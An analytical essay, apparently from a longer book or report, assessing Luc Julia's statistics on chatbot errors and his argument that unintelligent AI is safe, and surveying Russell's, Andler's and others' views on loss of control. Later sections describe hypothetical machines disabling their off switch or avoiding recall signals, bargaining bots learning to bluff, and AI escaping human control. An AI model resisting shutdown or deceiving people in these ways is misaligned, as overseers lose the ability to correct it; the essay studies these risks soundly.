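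Bang and colleagues tested the free version of ChatGPT available around the start of 2023. By the time of the Senate hearing, OpenAI had replaced it several times and had released reasoning models, which were much better at this sort of puzzle. The 64% figure was therefore out of date when it was quoted in 2025 as a fact about ChatGPT.

In his December 2025 talk, six months after the hearing, Julia gave ChatGPT's error rate as 40%. The figure very probably came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In September 2025 it published a test of ten leading chatbots in which ChatGPT repeated false claims 40% of the time. NewsGuard had picked ten false stories circulating in the news and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the story was true, and as someone trying to spread it. ChatGPT failed twelve of the thirty prompts. This was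 a sensible test of whether chatbots resist propaganda, but it didn't measure how often ChatGPT gets a recipe or a date wrong, because every question was built around a falsehood.

The same report can be used to check Julia's claim that errors are multiplying. Across all ten chatbots, the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Part of that rise reflects the fact that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 in 69) to 35%. The share of prompts on which they rejected the false story also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard attributed the change mainly to chatbots now searching the live web, where propagandists plant material for them to find. Julia instead blamed training on text written by other models, a problem that would need a different remedy.

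His 99% figure for specialised systems restricted to trusted data can also be checked. Lawyers have had such systems for some years, and in 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the leading ones with about two hundred legal questions. The tools looked up real cases and statutes before answering, but still invented or misrepresented something in 17% to 33% of their answers, depending on the product. GPT-4 without such a database did worse, so Julia was right that trusted data helps. Newer tools are surely better, and a system with a narrow enough task may well reach 99%, but trusted data alone isn't enough, because a system may find the right judgment and misread it.

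### Can a model know that it doesn't know?

Julia's explanation of why chatbots make things up holds up better, at least in part. He blames first the way they are scored, and then their lack of any internal means of telling true from false. In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI published much the same argument about scoring, that most tests reward a model for guessing rather than answering "I don't know".

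OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By the usual scoring the older model, o4-mini, is slightly better. It is also wrong almost three times as often.

These results count against Julia's second point. If models had no internal sign of whether an answer was likely to be true, the newer model would have left questions blank at random. Leaving half of them blank that way would have halved the right answers, from 24% to about 12%, but they hardly fell. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment. However, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already found in 2022 that large models could estimate fairly well which questions they would get right. The sign is imperfect, and models still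 give wrong answers with great confidence. It would be more defensible for Julia to say that models have only a poor internal sign of whether an answer is true, and that developers long trained them to ignore it.

Julia's remark about ChatGPT's record adoption also had a real source. In early 2023, analysts at the bank UBS called it the fastest growth of any consumer app they had seen. Meta's Threads broke the record that July, reaching 100 million sign-ups in five days, compared with two months for ChatGPT. Julia could object that Threads is only an app that drew its users from Instagram. Still, as with the 64%, he takes a figure from a genuine source, leaves out the conditions attached to it, and keeps using it after it is out of date.

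The need to simplify in a one-hour hearing reasonably excuses rounding 63.41 up to 64, but not presenting a score on puzzles as a rate for all answers, because Julia could have quickly added "on reasoning tests, in early 2023". A senator who believed that ChatGPT gave irrelevant answers a third of the time, and that it was getting worse, might reasonably have expected offices and schools to stop using it soon, and planning for that would have been a mistake.

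### The state's guest

French institutions had been consulting Julia for years before the hearing. In July 2019, six months after his first book came out, the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), which brings together unions, employers and associations to advise the government, published an interview with him. *Questions à Luc Julia* (2019) identifies him as Samsung's vice-president for innovation and says the CESE's economic section was preparing its own inquiry into AI.

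In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up a committee on generative AI, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and by Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Julia was a member, as were Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. In its report of March 2024, the committee made 25 recommendations and asked for about five billion euros of public money a year for five years. Julia's endorsement of the report doesn't conflict much with his book saying that AI doesn't exist, because he objects mostly to the name and has always liked the technology.

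His slogan has also reached Parliament. In November 2024 the office that advises both chambers on science published *Les nouveaux développements de l’intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), a long report by a deputy and two senators that uses the words of his title as a section heading. The phrase is common enough in France that they may not have taken it from him. Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas chose him, as a "pioneer of AI", to open a discussion of regulation before officials from the European Commission and from the French data protection and competition authorities.

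He is also a knight of the Legion of Honour, an officer of the National Order of Merit and a member of the French Academy of Technologies. Each new host could point to the previous ones. An official checking Julia's expertise will find a Senate hearing, a government committee and two decorations, and may take these for four separate judgements of his work. They may all be partly based on the same claim about Siri. If so, they are much weaker evidence of his expertise than four independent opinions would be.

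### When does it matter who is speaking?

Listeners can assess Julia's argument about the dog, the snake and the crocodile without knowing anything about him. He says how the classifier works and what happens when it is shown a crocodile, so anyone can check the steps for gaps. The argument is equally good whether or not he helped create Siri.

The 64% figure is different because someone who hears it in a committee room can't derive it. They have to trust that the study exists, that it measured what the speaker says, and that it still applies. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the speaker has expertise in this particular subject. Designing voice interfaces in the 1990s makes a person an authority on voice interfaces. The SRI systems and the first Siri were collections of separate parts, many with hand-written rules, so building them didn't teach anyone how often a large language model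 trained in 2025 would be wrong. Julia has since run research at Samsung and Renault, which is better evidence than Siri that he knows current systems, though people introducing him usually mention Siri first.

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this difficulty in a 2001 article on how a layperson can choose between experts. He listed five things a layperson can go by: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, how qualified people rate them (including through degrees and titles), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records were perhaps the most useful, because a layperson who can't follow a prediction can often still see whether it came true.

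Julia's titles would count somewhat in his favour, even after correction. Agreement among experts is less helpful, because equally eminent people contradict each other. Geoffrey Hinton thinks language models understand what they say, while LeCun thinks they understand rather little, and the two shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Julia's track record is mixed, as his remarks on the driverless car show.

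Julia is a carmaker's chief scientist, and he recommends the kind of small, specialised systems that carmakers use. Giraud makes his living from books and videos, and a video that attacks a well-known man attracts more viewers than one that agrees with him. These interests don't make either man wrong. Giraud has a doctorate in philosophy and no engineering career comparable to Julia's, but that doesn't matter when he disputes a published number, because anyone can check the study.

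Speakers deserve less trust if they are responsible for an inflated title. Julia isn't responsible for how every agency and podcast describes him, and "co-founder" may have been Daphni's mistake. "Co-creator" is harder to blame on others, since many events have used it over the years and he defends the history behind it. Listeners who learn how much that word leaves out have some reason to check his other claims more carefully, but no reason to reject them without hearing them.

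Goldman also thought that laypeople can learn from watching two experts argue, even when they can't judge the details, because they can see whether one can answer the other's objections. The senators couldn't do this on 18 June because Julia was the only witness. If LeCun or Mensch had testified alongside him, one of them might have asked which version of ChatGPT a figure came from, and the committee would have seen whether Julia could answer.

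## If AI is not really intelligent, is it therefore safe?

People who hear that AI is not intelligent often conclude that nobody needs to be afraid of it. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. AI systems have no real intelligence.
2. Only something with real intelligence could escape human control or do catastrophic harm.
3. So fears that AI will do either are baseless.

In their 2019 book, Julia and Khayat argue that AI is safe because it is not really intelligent. They dismiss predictions that robots will take over the world, then blame the whole trouble on the misleading name "artificial intelligence". They trace such fears back to the legend of the Golem, a humanlike creature that its maker could no longer control, and find "no scientific foundation" for the idea that robots will drive us to extinction. They end the chapter by concluding that there is "no artificial intelligence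 that is beyond our control". In the abstract of a conference talk with the same title as the book, Julia also complained of "a few charlatans" who make people believe that machines could one day take power.

Neither text states the middle premise, but the conclusion depends on it. If no machine is intelligent, it follows that no *intelligent* machine will harm us, but not that the machines we have are safe. Calling them unintelligent doesn't make them less dangerous, just as classing the killer whale as a dolphin doesn't make it less dangerous to seals.

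Julia and Khayat come closest to defending the premise when they discuss two Facebook chatbots. In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had stopped an experiment because the bots had invented a language and become uncontrollable. Julia and Khayat rightly say that the reality was much less exciting. They add that a robot with a specific task "cannot create another task on its own". If that were true of all machines, it would be a good reason to think that none could turn against its makers.

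But the experiment is a poor example of it. Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook had trained the bots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and scored each bot by the value of what it ended up with. When two bots kept learning from each other, their messages drifted away from English because the score did not reward English. Some bots also began to bluff, which nobody had asked them to do, because it raised their score. They asked for items that were worth nothing to them and then gave these up as a concession.

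Julia and Khayat also write that "the real danger of AI and robots comes from us, humans", since anyone could decide to program killer robots. A killer robot is dangerous whether or not it is intelligent, so they accept that AI without intelligence can do great harm. They are left with the narrower claim that such AI can't escape our control.

### What does each kind of harm require?

"Real intelligence" is too vague to test, so it helps to ask which properties make a machine dangerous. One is ability, which means doing some task well. Another is goal-directed behaviour, which means choosing actions by whether they bring about a certain result, as a chess program does. Andler and Khamassi add original autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ultimate goals, which they contrast with derived autonomy, choosing the means to a goal that somebody else has set. Many people would add consciousness.

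| Harm | Ability | Goal-directed behaviour | Original autonomy | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | yes | no | no | no |
| Accident | a little | no | no | no |
| Slow social damage | enough for people to rely on it | no | no | no |
| Loss of control | a great deal | yes | disputed | no |

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk of misuse with an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. Urbina's company used a program to design molecules for medicines, and the program marked down any molecule that was likely to be poisonous. The researchers reversed this, so that poisonous molecules scored higher. In under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, and a criminal would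 find them hard to make, but the list is equally dangerous whether or not the program that produced it is conscious.

Accidents can even result from too little ability. Julia and Khayat's own example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. American investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A more intelligent car would probably have braked. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

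Slow social damage depends mostly on how people change when they rely on a machine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of cases before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. If relying on the AI did weaken the doctors' skills, it did so even though the program only marks spots on a screen.

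Evidence for damage to whole societies is weaker. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell blamed social media algorithms for "disastrous consequences for democratic systems", arguing that they learn to get more clicks by changing what users like. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed for thousands of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election, they found no measurable change in political polarisation after three months. Three months may be too short, and the study did not test the effect of a whole country using the algorithm for years, but nobody has shown that the harm is as large as Russell says.

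*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that such harms could also make other disasters worse. For instance, a country where nobody trusts the news would handle a deadly epidemic badly. AI could contribute to a catastrophe in this way even if it were far less capable than the machines Julia calls impossible.

### A capable machine with the wrong instructions

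Of these harms, the deflationary premise is plausible mainly for loss of control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, has given the best-known argument that loss of control could happen without anything like a human mind.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

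1. People can't state completely and correctly what they want.
2. A machine with an incomplete objective will sacrifice things the objective leaves out whenever that helps to achieve it.
3. The more capable the machine is, the more such sacrifices it can find and the harder it is to stop.
4. So a sufficiently capable machine could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

King Midas made the mistake in the first step when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, because his food turned to gold too. In a more modest example from Andler and Khamassi, an engineer tells a robot to move an object as fast as possible, and the robot may throw the object across the room and break it.

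Russell writes that there is "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness", because we put in the dangerous objectives ourselves. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes an earlier statement in which he said the danger was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". In 2022 he also agreed with much of what the deflationists said about existing systems. He called the systems' understanding of language "brittle and often parrot-like" and thought that general-purpose AI would need several breakthroughs.

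Russell argued in 2019 against the usual reply that we could switch such a machine off. He said that a very capable machine would have prepared for this, even without a wish to live, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Suppose a program has to copy a bank's records by morning and succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20% chance that a technician will stop it overnight. Its chance of finishing is 76% (0.8 × 95%) if it leaves the off switch alone and 95% if it disables the switch. A program that ranks plans only by their chance of success will disable the switch if it knows about it and is able to do so.

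Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. Imagine a household assistant that could save a family money by cancelling their holiday. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be good for them, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would be bad, worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it announces the plan and lets the family switch it off, it can expect 6 points, because the family will stop only the bad plan. Put generally, where *U* is the plan's value to the family and E is the average over what the machine thinks possible:

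E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Leaving people in charge (the left side) is worth at least as much as the best the machine can do alone (the right side), assuming the family knows what is good for them and reacts in time. If the machine is already certain that *U* is 10, it gains nothing by waiting for them. Two equally able machines, neither of them conscious, can therefore differ greatly in how easily people can control them.

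Russell's argument fits LLMs less well than it fits the programs he had in mind. Nobody gives an LLM a single formula to maximise for ever, and a current model asked to cut a hospital's costs will not suggest turning away the patients, because it has learned from human text most of the unspoken conditions that Midas forgot. However, a machine may represent a condition without giving it any weight. Russell made this reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Andler and Khamassi cite studies from 2024 in which leading models sometimes departed from their instructions or rules.

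Julia's remark that the danger comes from us doesn't remove the problem, since giving a machine the wrong objective is also a human mistake. Swoboda and colleagues examine the more general idea that we should correct human failings instead of worrying about machines taking over. They point out that every technological disaster involves some human failing if you go back far enough, so the observation gives little guidance. To know which failings matter most for AI, somebody has to study how a machine might get out of control.

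### Andler's strange intelligence

Andler accepts the strongest form of the premise, that no machine could have intelligence in the human sense, but he still regards AI as dangerous. In the introduction to his 2023 book, he calls the pursuit of humanlike AI with the greatest possible autonomy "incoherent, dangerous and useless".

He calls the goal incoherent because real autonomy, the kind people have, is a mystery, so nobody can say what a machine with it would be. He thinks the goal is useless because we need docile, powerful and versatile tools, not "pseudo-persons", and dangerous because it can only produce systems that are hard to understand and even harder to control. An impossible goal can be dangerous because of what people build while pursuing it, just as some alchemists poisoned themselves with mercury while trying and failing to turn lead into gold.

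Andler has since described, with Khamassi, what such systems might be like. They call AI far stronger than today's "overpowered" (*surpuissante*) and argue that it might exceed us in some respects without ever passing through a human stage. We would notice this "strange intelligence" by its results. A system might tell us, perhaps unasked, where to drill for water, and be right every time, although we could not have found the water ourselves and could not work out how the system found it. They compare our likely astonishment to what we feel about octopuses and migrating birds.

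They say that such a system would escape our control precisely because we wouldn't understand how it worked. The present trajectory only has to continue long enough to make a clear difference in quality, without any exotic invention or endless progress. They also imagine software agents at every level of the programs we use, until we lose track of where the things that reach us by computer come from.

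So two authors who doubt or deny that AI is intelligent in the way we are think it could outgrow our control. If they are right about control, Julia's version of the inference fails. But they think it is exaggerated to fear that these systems will be truly superhuman and use their intelligence to subjugate or eradicate our species.

### Does a machine need a will of its own to harm us?

Andler and Khamassi doubt the worst scenarios because these seem to presuppose original autonomy. They illustrate the point with an "autonomous" submarine that retrieves an object from a wreck. The submarine chooses its route and movements, but its operator decided to send it, and it would do nothing without the instructions an engineer wrote. They write that an AI would seem to be a real danger only if it were fully autonomous and decided, for example, to attack humanity. They cannot say clearly what it would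 mean for a machine to become autonomous in that way. They offer this argument tentatively and go on to ask whether they were wrong to be alarmed.

If no machine can set its own ultimate goals, none will adopt the destruction of humanity as an ultimate goal. But a machine might still do something destructive as a means to a goal it was given. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the boy orders a broom to fetch water and forgets the word that stops it. The house floods because the broom keeps carrying out his order, not because it bears him a grudge.

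The submarine could cause trouble in the same way. Suppose its designers train it by trial and error and score it only on the objects it brings back. The operator can call off a dive by sending a sound signal. The submarine will complete more dives on routes the signal doesn't reach, so training will favour those routes. After enough training, the submarine will be hard to recall, though everyone involved only wanted it to recover objects.

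Andler and Khamassi themselves describe robots that choose intermediate goals. A robot whose final goal is to become unbeatable at chess may decide to recharge its battery, then practise picking up the pieces, and only then play. It can't decide that it would rather watch others play today, which is why philosophers object to calling it autonomous. But recharging the battery is a modest form of self-preservation that follows from a goal about chess. Russell relies on this mechanism, so this derived autonomy seems to be enough for a machine to resist being stopped.

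Ending humanity would take much more than an unruly submarine. A machine would need broad abilities and access to a great deal of equipment, and everyone who might have stopped it would have to fail. Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that people will have many chances to intervene, which the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up by advising against building a doomsday computer. They find it more promising to intervene before such a machine exists than afterwards, because a machine much more capable than its operators might get round them.

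Andler made a similar point when he told Forestier that people who worry about AI's autonomy forget that making it more autonomous is a human decision. That is a good reason to decide carefully, but many companies and governments are deciding separately, and one of them may decide badly. Andler and Khamassi also have less reason than most to count on intervening later, since they define overpowered AI as something we would no longer control. They may be right that extinction is unlikely, but AI's lack of original autonomy doesn't show it. They would need a separate argument that people could still stop a system they don't understand.

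### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

Andler and Khamassi recommend scepticism when the people who profit from AI are the first to warn of its dangers. They cite the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who thinks that the heads of AI companies have commercial and political motives. A warning that a product could end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful, and it helps the companies establish themselves as the indispensable experts when a government considers regulating them. Andler suggested to Forestier that vanity may also play a part, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, presents himself in his warnings as more or less the most important human being in history.

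All this may be true of some executives, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from people's fear of fire, but fires are still dangerous. The warnings are also much older than the companies. In 1951, when there was no AI product to sell, Alan Turing said in a lecture that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

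Swoboda and colleagues add that industries usually play down the risks of their products, as tobacco companies did. Elsewhere in their chapter, Andler and Khamassi also compare the AI industry to tobacco companies, and suspect it of minimising damage and exaggerating benefits. The two suspicions are compatible if companies talk about distant dangers to avoid talking about present ones. But then we would expect them to welcome laws about distant dangers, at least in public. When California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

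People who offer reassurance about AI can also have a financial interest in doing so. Julia was a vice-president at Samsung when he accused the alarmists of endangering research, and Yann LeCun was working for Facebook when he argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless we built one in. Their jobs don't prove either of them wrong. Readers who discount claims made by people with a financial interest should do so on both sides, and then consider the arguments that remain.

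### Do they distract from present harms?

Andler and Khamassi also worry that hypothetical long-term risks distract us from much more immediate ones. They cite Meta, which ignored its own staff's warnings that Instagram's recommendations were harming teenagers' body image, and Google, which dropped its ban on using AI for weapons or surveillance. They think the existential threat may really come from a few individuals who have nearly unlimited power over AI and are determined to win the race, whatever it does to people's rights or the environment.

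*Nature*'s editors made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. They urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

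The experiments measured what individuals think after reading some headlines, while the complaint is largely about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A ministry with ten AI specialists can't assign all ten to fake videos and all ten to runaway systems. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there can be such trade-offs, for example because cleaning prejudice out of training data may do nothing against a takeover. But they find little sign that present harms have lost out overall. The governor who vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks signed several others on fake content the same year. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the caution about interests applies here too.)

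Some measures serve both purposes. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would have helped after the Uber crash, and it would also help if a system began to evade its operators.

The complaint also assumes that the distant risk is too small to deserve much attention, which is the point in dispute. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Nobody knows the real probability, and anyone can get an alarming figure by multiplying an invented probability by eight billion. But dismissing the risk requires a reason to think its probability is extremely small, and the claim that AI isn't really intelligent doesn't provide one.

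### No more power than the task needs

The deflationary view does count against some frightening stories. Films often give machines human motives such as ambition, resentment or a longing for freedom. If Andler is right that nothing matters to a machine, humiliation will not drive a chatbot to rebel. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that treating AI as humanlike makes speculative minds seem vivid, and this may lead people to overestimate how likely such stories are. Russell can agree with all of this, since his argument does not depend on machines having emotions. A company that takes his argument seriously will spend less time looking for signs of malice in its systems and more time examining what they are trained to achieve and what they have permission to do.

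The claim also discourages people from trusting machines too much. Andler told Forestier that AI might one day work out complete public policies, such as one for supplying an African country with drinking water. If enough of these policies seemed good, people might hand over whole areas of government, perhaps even nuclear deterrence, and stop debating them, even though the successes might have been partly luck or have depended on conditions nobody had noticed. Someone who remembers that the system has no stake in the outcome is perhaps less likely to trust it blindly.

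Andler recommends what he calls a principle of moderation. He thinks we should use AI only when its advantages, all things considered, clearly outweigh the foreseeable drawbacks and dangers, and even then only systems just powerful enough for the task. He compares this to subsidiarity, the principle that the European Union should act only where its member states can't do the job well enough themselves.

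A town library that wants to answer questions about its opening hours can post the hours on its website. If it also wants to help readers find books, it could use a language model that searches the catalogue, but it has no reason to give that model access to the staff's email. The advice is sound whether or not the model is intelligent. Julia's preference for small, specialised systems leads to much the same choices.

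Andler adds that engineers should design systems so that people have the main role in practice, not just in theory, because habit, laziness and pressure to produce more will otherwise lead people to give it up. The Uber car, for example, officially had a human supervisor, but the job was to watch a machine that hardly ever needed help.

The principle is hard to follow in practice. One large general model is often cheaper than a small one made for a single task, so a library may well end up with a far more powerful system than it needs. The library can still limit what the model can access. Some tasks also require very powerful systems. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 required far more capability than a catalogue search has. The same ability that helps to design a medicine can also help to design a poison.

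The word "foreseeable" also raises a difficulty, because Andler writes in the same introduction that it is very hard to guess what an AI system can do in a given field, or why it succeeds or fails there. If he is right, a list of foreseeable dangers will usually be too short. Anyone applying his principle would therefore have to leave a wide safety margin, try a system first where its mistakes would do little harm, and make sure people can still do the work if they have to switch it off.
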